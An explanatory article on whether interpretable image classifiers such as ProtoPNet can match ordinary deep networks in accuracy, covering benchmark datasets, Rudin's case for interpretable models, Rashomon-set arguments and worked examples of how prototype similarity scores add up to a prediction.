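# Can interpretable image classifiers match ordinary deep networks? The evidence from ProtoPNet and related designs

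## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one of a fixed list of categories: a species of bird, a model of car, a diagnosis. Since about 2012 the most accurate programs for the task have been deep neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers fitted to example images, not from rules that a programmer wrote. Nobody can read off from those numbers why a network labelled one photograph a clay-colored sparrow and the next a Brewer's sparrow. Research on interpretable image classification tries to build classifiers whose reasons a person can follow. Its best-known design is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built to classify a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures. (The work reached the NeurIPS conference in 2019, the date that most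 people attach to it.)

Published claims disagree about how much accuracy such designs lose. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wrote that prototype networks had so far been about as accurate as the networks they derive from. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, called building interpretable models with comparable accuracy an unresolved challenge. Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, reported a prototype design that is more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly due to people using "comparable" for different comparisons.

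### From pixels to a class score

A classifier receives a colour picture as a block of numbers. In the ProtoPNet bird experiments, each picture is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about 150,000 numbers in total. The backbone, which is nearly all of the network, turns these into a much coarser grid of feature vectors. ProtoPNet's grid is 7 by 7, and each position holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, called a latent patch. A latent patch corresponds only loosely to a region of the picture, because the backbone's layers mix information between neighbouring positions. The vector over a bird's head, for example, can depend on pixels well outside the head. Vision transformers, a newer family of backbones, mix information across the whole picture. In *When Does Looking Closer Pay Off?*, Kriuk and Sobhy (2026) used one that divides a picture of the same size into a 16-by-16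 grid with 384 numbers per cell.

Training, rather than a designer, determines what these numbers represent. One might rise when an image contains yellow feathers, while another might rise in response to a pattern that has no name.

The last layer of an ordinary classifier is simple by comparison. Write $z_{u,v}$ for the feature vector at row $u$ and column $v$ of a grid with $H$ rows and $W$ columns. A common arrangement averages the vectors and then takes a weighted sum for each class $k$:

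$$\bar z = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} z_{u,v}, \qquad s_k = w_k \cdot \bar z + b_k .$$

The class with the highest score $s_k$ is the prediction, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Many transformers skip the averaging and instead use one extra vector that summarises the picture. Either way, with 512 features and 200 bird species, the last layer has 102,400 weights. Although anyone can check the arithmetic, nobody can say what feature 317 represents or why the backbone gave it a high value for this picture.

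Training adjusts all these numbers until the network assigns high probability to the correct labels for its training pictures. Researchers usually start with a backbone that has already learned from a large general collection of pictures (a pretrained backbone). They attach a new last layer, then either continue training the whole network on the new pictures or freeze the backbone and train only the last layer.

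### Black boxes, explanations and constrained models

Rudin uses "black box" for both a function too complicated for any person to comprehend and a function that its owner keeps secret. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is secret, but Rudin suspects from its documentation that people could understand it if the company published it. Deep image classifiers are usually public but too complicated to understand. Anyone can download the code and weights of a standard backbone and still not know why it made a particular decision.

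A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's decision that a separate method produces afterwards. For images, it is usually a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture that marks the pixels with the most influence on a class score. In an example from Rudin, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one photograph of a dog. They show which pixels were influential, but not what the network computed from them or why the same pixels would support both classes. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what the model actually computed. Because a post-hoc method is separate from the model, its explanations can be unfaithful without anyone noticing.

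An inherently interpretable model avoids the second step because its designers have constrained its form so that its computation serves as the explanation. Rudin's simplest example uses three rules to predict whether someone will be re-arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors; for everyone else it predicts none. The rule that applied explains the prediction. Rudin does not think a single definition of interpretability can cover every field, and short rules don't help with photographs, since a rule about the brightness of one pixel means nothing. For pictures, Rudin starts from the way experts justify an identification to each other, by pointing at parts and saying why they matter.

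A prototype network is an image classifier whose last stage compares an image with a stored set of prototypes. Each prototype is a feature vector that usually comes from a patch of a training image. The network measures how close the latent patches of a new image are to each prototype and computes the class scores from those similarities.

A prototype network is thus a deep network. Chen and colleagues took standard backbones, including VGG-16, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, already trained on the ImageNet collection, and added two small layers and a prototype stage on top. Schlinge and colleagues similarly describe the whole family as models that often use a pretrained black box to extract features. The constraint applies only from the grid of feature vectors onward, so the steps from the pixels to the grid remain as hard to follow as they were in the original backbone.

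Having prototypes does not by itself make a model inherently interpretable. Carretero and colleagues mention EPIC, a method that transforms the final-layer features of a trained classifier so that they yield prototype explanations, without changing any of its predictions. These explanations are post-hoc, even though they use example patches. In ProtoPNet, the model uses the prototypes to calculate its prediction, so removing one can change the prediction.

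### The benchmark datasets

Most of the evidence comes from fine-grained classification, the task of telling apart categories that resemble each other. Kriuk and Sobhy's typical examples are two warbler species that differ in bill shape and two model years of a sedan that differ in their grilles. The task suits prototype networks because the distinguishing features tend to be small parts that a person can point to. It is also a rather small part of what people want image classifiers to do.

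The standard test is CUB-200-2011, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with about 60 photographs of most species. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected the pictures from Flickr and paid online workers to filter them, draw a box around each bird and mark the positions of 15 body parts. They noted that some pairs of species, especially sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even to expert bird watchers. Their best attempt in 2011 correctly identified 10.3% of birds from whole photographs and 17.3% when they supplied the true positions of the parts, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Researchers later used the part labels to check whether a prototype that seems to stand for a wing actually matches wings.

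Stanford Cars has 16,185 pictures. In *Collecting a Large-Scale Dataset of Fine-Grained Cars*, Krause, Deng and colleagues started from a website's list of all cars made since 1990 and merged the types whose pictures looked alike, so cars that differ only in the engine share a class. They described 197 classes, but the version in general use has 196. Oxford-IIIT Pet is smaller, with 7,349 pictures of 25 dog breeds and 12 cat breeds.

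The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training pictures in 1,000 categories of objects and animals, and the field has used it as a general benchmark. According to *DINOv3* (2025), the best score for networks trained on labelled pictures rose from 59.3% in 2012 to 89.5% in 2023. Many backbones are also pretrained on ImageNet, which causes a problem for the bird results. Caltech warns on the download page for CUB that some CUB pictures also appear in ImageNet, so a pretrained backbone may already have been trained on some of the test pictures. This overlap should affect a comparison between two classifiers with the same pretrained backbone less than it affects their absolute scores, because both classifiers have the same advantage.

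Some CUB experiments crop each photograph to the box around the bird, while others use the whole photograph. Two accuracy figures for CUB may therefore come from tasks of different difficulty. In a comparison that Chen and colleagues compiled, one older classifier scored 70.5% with boxes and 63.0% without.

### What it means to match

"Match" can mean that the prototype network is as accurate as its same-backbone baseline, the ordinary classifier on the same backbone without the interpretable layer. This comparison isolates the effect of the interpretability constraint on accuracy. Rudin asks whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. Comparing a prototype network on an old backbone with an ordinary network on a new one is a milder form of the same mistake.

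The baseline also needs the same training recipe as the interpretable model. Kriuk and Sobhy's experiments show why, although they don't involve prototypes. Their classifier re-examines selected regions of a picture at higher resolution. Its apparent advantage over an ordinary high-resolution network came mainly from an extra term in the training objective. When they added that term to the ordinary network's training, they found no detectable difference in accuracy on four of five datasets.

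Deciding whether two accuracies are close enough to count as equal is partly a matter of judgment. The CUB test set has 5,794 pictures, so one percentage point of accuracy is about 58 pictures. Chen and colleagues call ProtoPNet's accuracy comparable to its baselines' with a loss of at most 3.5 points, or up to about 200 more misclassified pictures. Training the same network twice also gives slightly different scores, and Kriuk and Sobhy warn that this variation can be about as large as the gains papers report.

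"Match" can also mean to equal the best classifier available, whatever its backbone. Chen and colleagues also made a similar claim, that several ProtoPNets added together were on par with some of the best deep models of the time. The best models have improved a great deal since then. The table compares a present-day baseline for prototype research, an ordinary classifier on the small ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, with two large pretrained backbones that stay frozen under a linear last layer.

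| Accuracy (%) | ConvNeXt-Tiny (Carretero and colleagues) | DINOv3, 7 billion parameters (*DINOv3*) | PE-core, pretrained with text (*DINOv3*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 84.2 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| Stanford Cars | 87.8 | 95.0 | 96.5 |
| Oxford Pets | 91.0 | 97.0 | 98.7 |

The gaps are approximate because the training set-ups differ, but they are not small. A prototype network that matched the ConvNeXt-Tiny baseline on birds would still make more than twice as many errors as PE-core. Specialised fine-grained classifiers are about as accurate as the large backbones. *Beyond Frequency* (2025), for example, reports 92.7% accuracy on CUB and 94.8% on Cars.

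That gap is between ordinary networks, so it reflects their backbones and pretraining, and none of it is evidence against prototypes. A hospital or company choosing a system would still care about it, but a paper that reports only the same-backbone comparison leaves it out.

Comparing models cannot settle whether a classifier is good enough for a real decision. That depends on how much harm each kind of error does, what people would do without the system, and whether the images it receives in use resemble those in the test. Rudin describes a chest X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable" printed in the image, which reflects the machine used rather than the state of the patient's lungs. Relying on that word would improve the network's score on a test set from the same hospitals, but could lead to errors with new equipment. Schlinge and colleagues test for a similar weakness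 using animal pictures, which they divided so that the backgrounds in training differ from those in the test.

Two networks with equal accuracy can make different mistakes. In one of Kriuk and Sobhy's bird comparisons, two networks differed by only one correct answer out of 5,794 pictures. Yet the first was right on 48 pictures that the second got wrong, and the second was right on 47 that the first got wrong. Which pictures a network gets wrong hardly matters with birds, but it might matter a good deal with tumours.

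### Accuracy and understanding

All three of those standards concern whether a model's answers are correct, which is separate from whether anyone understands the model. Researchers often call a model interpretable by definition, so it can get that label for its architecture alone, before anyone has tried to use its explanations. Carretero and colleagues, for instance, list nine prototype and related models as interpretable by design and a standard convolutional network as not.

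ProtoPNet adds up the same similarity scores that it shows the user, so its explanation is faithful to that extent. The display also sets a patch of the new picture beside a patch of a training picture, say two heads. The network matches these patches by their feature vectors from the backbone, so the match could be due to the colour, the lighting or a branch behind the bird. A user would naturally assume instead that the network matched the heads for the reason a person would, perhaps the stripe over the eye.

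People may also misuse a faithful explanation. Schlinge and colleagues note that confirmation bias and subjective readings make it hard for users to guess a model's prediction from its explanation, and they conclude that prototype models are not yet reliable enough for AI-assisted decisions. Test-set accuracy can't confirm or refute that conclusion. To test it, researchers have to alter the images and check whether the similarity scores change as the explanation suggests, or show people the explanations and count how often they catch the model's errors.

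## The argument for interpretable models and whether it reaches images

Rudin's *Stop Explaining* paper (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2019) is about decisions such as bail, parole, diagnosis and lending. Organisations were using complicated models for these decisions and adding a separate method to explain the results. Rudin argues that they should instead use models that need no separate explanation. Most of the paper's evidence comes from tabular data, with columns such as age and number of prior offences. Image classification comes up late, as a challenge for researchers. Much of the argument applies easily to photographs, but the part about accuracy does not.

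### Five objections to explaining black boxes

Rudin first calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, a position that still allows for trade-offs in particular cases. Her example of the myth is a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which accuracy falls as models become easier to explain. The chart has no units on its axes and no data behind it. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find problems in the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly.

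The next objection is that post-hoc explanations are unfaithful. If an explanation reproduced everything the black box computes, people could use it instead, so a separate explanation has to be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user can't tell which. Agreement on predictions isn't enough either, because the explanation might use different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, the commercial re-arrest score, and found that race helped to predict it. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, since age and criminal history are both correlated with race.

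*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, accepts that such explanations are approximations but argues that they can still give clinicians a working understanding of a system, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. These benefits are compatible with Rudin's point, because an explanation could help on average and still mislead a doctor about a particular patient.

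Explanations can also leave out too much. Rudin gives the example of the saliency maps that look the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". She adds that researchers tend to publish only the map for the correct class, which hides the problem. Saliency maps tend to highlight edges whatever the class, so even a network that is always wrong could produce sensible-looking maps.

The last two objections are about the people who use a model. A judge may know something that the model doesn't, such as how serious the current crime was, and a black box makes it hard for the judge to know how far to adjust the score. Complicated models also make human error more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

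The worry about clerical errors mostly disappears with images, because nobody enters pixels by hand. The other objections to explanations apply to images at least as strongly as to tables. A radiologist who knows a patient's history, for example, has the same difficulty as the judge. But only an interpretable model that is accurate enough can show that there is something better to use than explanations.

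### COMPAS, three rules and two proposed mandates

For re-arrest prediction, Rudin can point to such a model. The three rules about age, sex and prior offences came from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the rule list $f$ with the lowest value of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[f \text{ misclassifies example } i]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f).$$

The first term is the error rate on $n$ training examples, and the size is the number of rules. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.01 means accepting up to one percentage point more error to remove one rule. CORELS found the best possible list for data from Broward County, Florida, in under a minute. On that data, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives.

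This is good evidence against paying for COMPAS but weaker evidence about complex machine learning, because COMPAS is a questionnaire score that experts designed without machine learning. Rudin also cites more direct evidence from studies in which standard machine learning methods predicted re-arrest about as well as interpretable ones.

Rudin offers two proposals for regulators. The stricter one would forbid deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Both would go further than the European Union's data protection rules, which in her reading require an explanation but don't make clear whether it must be accurate or complete. She concedes that applying the stricter rule too broadly could drive companies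 away from useful work.

The stricter mandate would have no effect in a field where no interpretable model matches the black boxes. It also doesn't define a margin for "the same level", so an image classifier three points less accurate than its same-backbone baseline might or might not count. The weaker mandate avoids this problem because it only requires people to run the comparison and publish it.

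### The Rashomon set argument

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many fields. If many models are accurate on a dataset, at least one is probably interpretable. The statistician Leo Breiman named this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made the argument precise. Let $\mathcal F$ be a class of models, $\hat L(f)$ the average loss of model $f$ on the training data, and $\hat f$ the model with the lowest loss. For a margin $\theta$, the Rashomon set is

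$$\hat R(\mathcal F,\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}.$$

If the loss is the error rate and $\theta=0.01$, the set contains every model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole model class.

The argument then compares a complex class $\mathcal F_2$ with a simpler class $\mathcal F_1$ inside it. For example, $\mathcal F_2$ could be all linear models and $\mathcal F_1$ the linear models with only a few non-zero coefficients, all of them whole numbers. It runs as follows:

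1. Every model in the Rashomon set of $\mathcal F_2$ has a model from $\mathcal F_1$ within distance $\delta$. Distance here measures how much two models' outputs differ across the possible inputs.
2. The loss is smooth: two models at distance $\delta$ differ in loss by at most $K\delta$, for some constant $K$.
3. The Rashomon set is large enough to contain $B$ balls of radius $\delta$ that don't overlap.
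4. By step 1, each ball contains a model from $\mathcal F_1$. Since the balls don't overlap, these are $B$ different models, and all of them are in the Rashomon set.

So at least $B$ simple models are nearly as accurate as the best complex one. The theorem also bounds the gap between each simple model's training loss and its expected loss on new data, and the bound depends only on the complexity of $\mathcal F_1$.

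Step 1 implies that some simple model lies within $\delta$ of the best model $\hat f$, so its loss is at most $K\delta$ higher. If $K\delta$ is no more than $\theta$, this is enough to put that simple model in the Rashomon set, however small the set is. The size of the set matters more when the simple class is a rough approximation, because the set then has to be wide enough to contain a whole ball.

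The same paper gives a simplified example in which the complex class has 100,000 models and the simple class is a random sample of them. If 1% of the complex models are good, a sample of 526 has a more than 99% chance of including a good one. If only 0.1% are good, a similar chance requires a sample of 5,156. Semenova and colleagues admit that nobody would choose a simple class at random. The simple models could all be clustered far from the good ones, and then a large Rashomon set wouldn't help.

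People can rarely check these conditions directly. Semenova and colleagues suggest comparing very different algorithms on the dataset. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO. Seven methods, including boosted trees and an eight-layer neural network, had accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%. An interpretable two-layer additive model was the most accurate, although most of the differences are within the variation between test splits. A decision tree with seven leaves was about 72% accurate. FICO had released the data for a competition to explain black boxes, and the organisers had assumed that no accurate interpretable model existed.

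### Why noise makes the set larger

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that many tabular datasets have large Rashomon sets because their outcomes are partly random. For example, the police may rearrest one of two people with identical records and not the other, and no model can predict which.

If a model is wrong on a fraction $e$ of cases, flipping each label with probability $\rho$ changes its error rate to $e+\rho(1-2e)$. With $e=5\%$ and $\rho=20\%$, the error rate rises to 23%. The variance of the loss on a single case, which is the error rate times one minus the error rate, rises from about 0.05 to 0.18. This higher variance makes performance on the training data a poorer guide to performance on new data. An analyst who checks for overfitting finds it in complex models and moves to a simpler class, where a larger share of the models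 are close to the best.

The experiments fit this account. As Semenova and colleagues added noise to four datasets, cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out parts of the data) selected shallower decision trees. Across 19 datasets, simpler model classes had higher Rashomon ratios. When they added up to 25% label noise to 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental, without tight theoretical bounds. Apart from one result on linear regression, the theory covers only problems with two classes, whereas CUB has 200.

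They also bound how much the good models can disagree. On average, two different patterns of predictions from the Rashomon set differ on at most a fraction

$$2(\hat L(\hat f)+\theta)\bigl(1-\hat L(\hat f)-\theta\bigr)+2\theta$$

of the training examples. With $\theta=0.01$, this is about 0.45 when the best model has a 30% error rate and about 0.06 when it has a 1% error rate. So when the best model is nearly perfect, the other good models must make nearly the same predictions. They could still compute those predictions in different ways, and an interpretable model that agreed with the black box on every picture would belong to the set too.

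### From table columns to pixels

In 2019, Rudin wrote that if the theory holds, interpretable models should exist across domains. Rudin (2025) makes a narrower claim in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. She separates noisy problems from non-noisy ones and puts computer vision in the second group, because a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. She says that the Rashomon effect may not exist to the same extent there, and that enormously complex neural networks dominate the field. Rudin and colleagues also note that the Rashomon set can be extremely small when a complicated function determines the labels without randomness, which is close to the situation in recognising objects in photographs.

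The choice of algorithm hardly mattered on the FICO loan data, but it matters a great deal for images, where the best score on ImageNet rose by 30 percentage points in eleven years as networks improved. Rudin and colleagues themselves say that the clear best choice for image data is convolutional networks and transformers, which exploit the structure of pictures.

A Rashomon set can also be large without noise. Rudin and colleagues mention MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with clean labels on which almost any method does well because the classes are far apart. Fine-grained classification is nearly the opposite, since its categories are close together by design. Its labels aren't perfectly clean either, because even experts find some of the sparrows in CUB hard to tell apart. Some medical images are noisier still. Whether a scan shows a fracture depends almost entirely on the image,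 but whether the patient will have cancer in five years depends on much that the image doesn't show. By Rudin's reasoning, the argument for interpretable models should work better for predictions like the cancer one.

A more basic difficulty is that step 1 of the argument requires simple models to lie close to the good complex ones. For re-arrest prediction, the simple models are short rules about data columns that are meaningful on their own, unlike single pixels.

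Approximation theory suggests how large the difference is. Semenova and colleagues list a standard result for approximating smooth functions of $d$ inputs by functions made of $N$ constant pieces, such as decision trees. The error is at most proportional to $N^{-1/d}$, so halving this bound takes $2^d$ times as many pieces. For 10 inputs, that is a factor of 1,024. For the 150,528 numbers in a 224-by-224 colour picture, the factor has more than 45,000 digits. These factors come from a worst-case upper bound, so they don't rule out a good simple approximation. For the 23 inputs in the FICO data, the factor is about 8 million, yet a seven-leaf tree does well. But nobody in this debate has proposed a simple class of models that might do well on pixels.

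Prototype networks avoid the problem by having the backbone learn the features. The two classes in the argument then become ordinary networks and networks that end in a comparison with prototypes. The second class isn't simpler in the theorem's sense, since its backbone has just as many fitted parameters. It also isn't a subset of the first, at least when the backbone is fixed, because a weighted sum of similarities to prototypes is a different kind of function from a weighted sum of averaged features. We therefore can't use the theorem to predict whether a prototype network will match a baseline with the same backbone.

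Some of the reasoning may still apply to the final stage. A good pretrained backbone can separate the classes widely in its feature space, much as the digits are separated in MNIST. The large frozen backbones in the DINOv3 comparison were more than 92% accurate on CUB with only a linear layer on top, so the bird species must be fairly well separated there. In such a space, many kinds of last layer should do well, perhaps including interpretable ones. That would explain why using prototypes need not reduce accuracy much, but it is no reason to think that an interpretable model could replace the backbone.

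### What Rudin claims about vision

Rudin is more careful about images than her paper's title suggests. She says she aims to show that interpretable vision models as accurate as black boxes "could exist". She also says that deep learning has brought major gains in vision, that interpretability is much harder to define there, and that designers can build in "some forms" of it without losing accuracy. Her evidence is the early work on ProtoPNet, a model she describes as "approximately as accurate" as the networks it came from and harder to train than an ordinary network.

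Rudin also says that she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a black box. She lists applications in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, but almost all her worked examples from these fields use tabular data. The example for ProtoPNet, which classifies images, is identifying a sparrow. By 2024, Rudin and colleagues were recommending interpretable models as the default for many high-stakes decisions. They made exceptions for models that are 100% accurate (their example is detecting lesions in medical images), for tasks where nobody needs a reason, such as outlining an organ in a scan, and for cases where there is no practical way to build an interpretable model. The last exception could cover a good deal of computer vision, depending on how well prototype networks and similar designs work.

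### Whether "interpretable" means anything definite

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objected that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished three things they might mean by a transparent model:

- A person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time (simulatability).
- Each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning (decomposability).
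- People understand the training procedure well enough to know, for instance, that it will reach a unique solution (algorithmic transparency).

Familiar simple models can fail these tests. Lipton pointed out that a linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

A prototype network does poorly by all three standards. A person can add up its similarity scores but can't work through the backbone. Its prototypes come with pictures, but the numbers inside them have no individual meaning, and Lipton says decomposability rules out models with anonymous features. Its training offers no more guarantees than that of other deep networks. People can follow its final stage, however, which makes the network partly transparent.

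Rudin replies that the lack of a single definition is not unusual, since accuracy also has many measures and people choose the one that suits their problem. She describes an interpretable model as one whose form makes it useful to someone or consistent with known facts about the subject. This is a fair reply for rule lists and medical scoring systems, which professionals were using long before machine learning. It is less convincing for images, where the people who built the networks also chose the definition. If the standard is usefulness to someone, only experiments with users can show whether a network meets it.

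### The case for proven accuracy

Some medical ethicists question whether interpretability should count for so much. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Surgeons, on the other hand, preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory about how breast cancer returns, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. On this view, a careful test of whether something works deserves more trust than an account of why it should. If a black box finds more tumours than an interpretable model, a hospital that chooses the interpretable model will miss tumours it could have found.

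Rudin would deny that hospitals usually have to choose between accuracy and interpretability, which is why the accuracy comparisons matter. A loss of three percentage points is harmless when classifying birds, but in a screening programme it would mean 30 more wrong answers per 1,000 people, and someone would have to show how patients benefited from the interpretable model.

Other ethicists reply that a diagnostic system helps patients through what doctors do with its output, not through test accuracy itself. Doctors may ignore a system they don't understand or follow it when it is wrong, so a slightly less accurate system that they understand could lead to better care. Test accuracy can also mislead more directly. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, but it existed because hospitals treated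 these patients more aggressively. Using the model to decide who gets that treatment would have put them in danger. The X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable" is a similar case with images.

These examples are reasons not to trust a score on old data. They are weaker evidence against the ethicists' main point, because the ethicists ask for tests of whether a system works in practice, and a trial in real use could have exposed both problems. But the trial would have exposed them later, perhaps after some harm to its patients. An explanation that shows a developer the word "portable" before then is useful if it is correct.

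### A theory in which the trade-off is a design flaw

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, make a stronger claim than Rudin's. They say that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. Their theory starts from a description of the user, someone with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time to reason, and sets three conditions for a model to be interpretable to that user:

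- The model and the user mean the same thing by each concept. If an object gets bigger, the model's score for "size" should go up, as the user's would.
- The concepts determine the output. If a model calls something an apple because it is small and round, changing the background shouldn't change the answer.
- The model combines concepts only in ways the user can follow, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions.

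Barbiero and colleagues turn each condition into a mathematical constraint. Designers can add the constraint to the training objective, which only encourages the model to comply, or build it into the architecture, which guarantees compliance even on unfamiliar inputs. They conclude that a model can satisfy the constraints and still represent whatever an unconstrained model can. In their experiments, language models built this way matched the performance of equivalent opaque ones.

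This existence claim goes further than the Rashomon argument because it doesn't depend on noisy data. But a model that can represent an accurate function may not learn it from a limited number of images. Also, the evidence of equal performance comes from text. The paper's vision experiments examine what concepts mean inside existing vision-language models and don't compare an interpretable image classifier with a baseline that has the same backbone.

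The conditions are still useful for examining prototype networks. The similarity scores determine the prediction, and a user can follow a short list of prototypes. Agreement about meaning is much less certain, because the scores depend on features that the backbone learned without reference to the user's vocabulary.

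## How ProtoPNet classifies an image

ProtoPNet developed from a network that compared whole pictures. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a network with an encoder that compresses a picture of a handwritten digit into 40 numbers. The network also stores 15 prototypes, each a point in the same 40-dimensional space. It measures the squared distance from a new digit to each prototype and takes a weighted sum of these distances for each class. A decoder turns the prototypes into pictures that people can look at. Most of them resembled real digits, including three ways of writing a 6. The network classified 99.22% of test digits correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network.

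According to Chen and colleagues, this design's decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes when trained on natural images. Whole-image prototypes also work poorly for classifying birds, because two species of sparrow may differ only around the head. ProtoPNet's prototypes therefore represent parts of images, and it has no decoder. As *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains, ProtoPNet moves each prototype onto the nearest patch of a training image from the same class, and people look at that patch instead of a decoder's output.

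### Comparing patches with prototypes

ProtoPNet passes a bird photograph through a backbone and two added layers to produce a 7-by-7 grid of latent patches. The added layers process each grid position separately, and the second maps every number to between 0 and 1.

Each of the 200 bird species has ten prototypes, so there are 2,000 in total. A prototype has as many numbers as a latent patch and belongs to one species from the start of training. The network compares prototype $p_j$ with the latent patch $z_{u,v}$ by adding up the squared differences between their numbers:

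$$d_{j,u,v}^2=\lVert z_{u,v}-p_j\rVert^2 .$$

It then converts the squared distance into a similarity:

$$\log\frac{d_{j,u,v}^2+1}{d_{j,u,v}^2+\epsilon}.$$

The logarithm is natural, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps the fraction finite when the two vectors are identical. Chen and colleagues give no value for it. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) sets it to one millionth in its variant, which makes the highest possible similarity about 13.8.

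The formula gives most of its range to very close matches:

| Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

Reducing the squared distance from 10 to 1 adds only 0.6 points to a patch's similarity score, while reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 2.3. Patches far from a prototype all score close to zero.

Each prototype now has 49 similarities, one for each position in the grid. ProtoPNet keeps only the largest, a step known as max pooling:

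$$s_j=\max_{u,v}\ \log\frac{d_{j,u,v}^2+1}{d_{j,u,v}^2+\epsilon}.$$

This makes the score independent of where the match occurs, which is useful because birds can be anywhere in a photograph. It also discards the arrangement of the parts. A wing prototype's best match could be above the bird's head, or at the same position as the head prototype's best match, without lowering the score.

The last layer takes a weighted sum of the 2,000 similarities for each class $k$:

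$$S_k=\sum_{j=1}^{2000} w_{k,j}\,s_j .$$

ProtoPNet predicts the class with the highest total. Unlike in an ordinary classifier, each input to the sum comes with a picture. With 200 classes, the layer that computes these totals has 400,000 weights, about four times as many as the last layer of an ordinary classifier with 512 features.

### Two scores turned back into distances

Chen and colleagues illustrate the design with a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow. One prototype, the head of a clay-colored sparrow, has a similarity of 3.954 to the closest patch of the photograph. Another, the head of a Brewer's sparrow, has a similarity of 1.447.

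These numbers mean little by themselves, but anyone can convert them back. If we ignore $\epsilon$, which is too small to matter here, solving the similarity formula for the squared distance gives

$$d^2=\frac{1}{e^{s}-1}.$$

For the clay-colored sparrow's head, $e^{3.954}$ is about 52.1, so the squared distance is $1/51.1\approx 0.020$ and the distance is 0.14. For the Brewer's sparrow's head, $e^{1.447}$ is about 4.25, so the squared distance is $1/3.25\approx 0.31$ and the distance is 0.55. So the photograph's best match is about four times as far from the Brewer's head as from the clay-colored head.

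If these vectors have 128 numbers each, a squared distance of 0.020 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.012 per number, on a scale from 0 to 1. The typical difference for the Brewer's head is about 0.05. Even this worse match is close in absolute terms, which is not surprising because people also find the two species hard to tell apart.

### Adding up the points

The same paper gives a fuller example, in which the network classifies a photograph as a red-bellied woodpecker. It shows three prototypes for that species and three for the red-cockaded woodpecker, each with its similarity, its weight and the product of the two.

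| Class | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied woodpecker | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| Sum of these three | | | 16.929 |
| Total for the class | | | 32.736 |
| Red-cockaded woodpecker | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
| Sum of these three | | | 6.962 |
| Total for the class | | | 16.886 |

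The red-bellied woodpecker scores 15.85 points higher. Most of this lead comes from higher similarities, since the weights are all close to 1. The softmax function converts the gap into odds of more than seven million to one between the two species, but these odds come from the network's arithmetic and don't measure the real chance of an error.

The three rows account for only 52% of the winning species' total and 41% of the other's. The remaining points come from each species' seven other prototypes and from any small weights on other species' prototypes. A reader who sees only the top three rows therefore sees about half of the calculation, although the rest is available in the same form.

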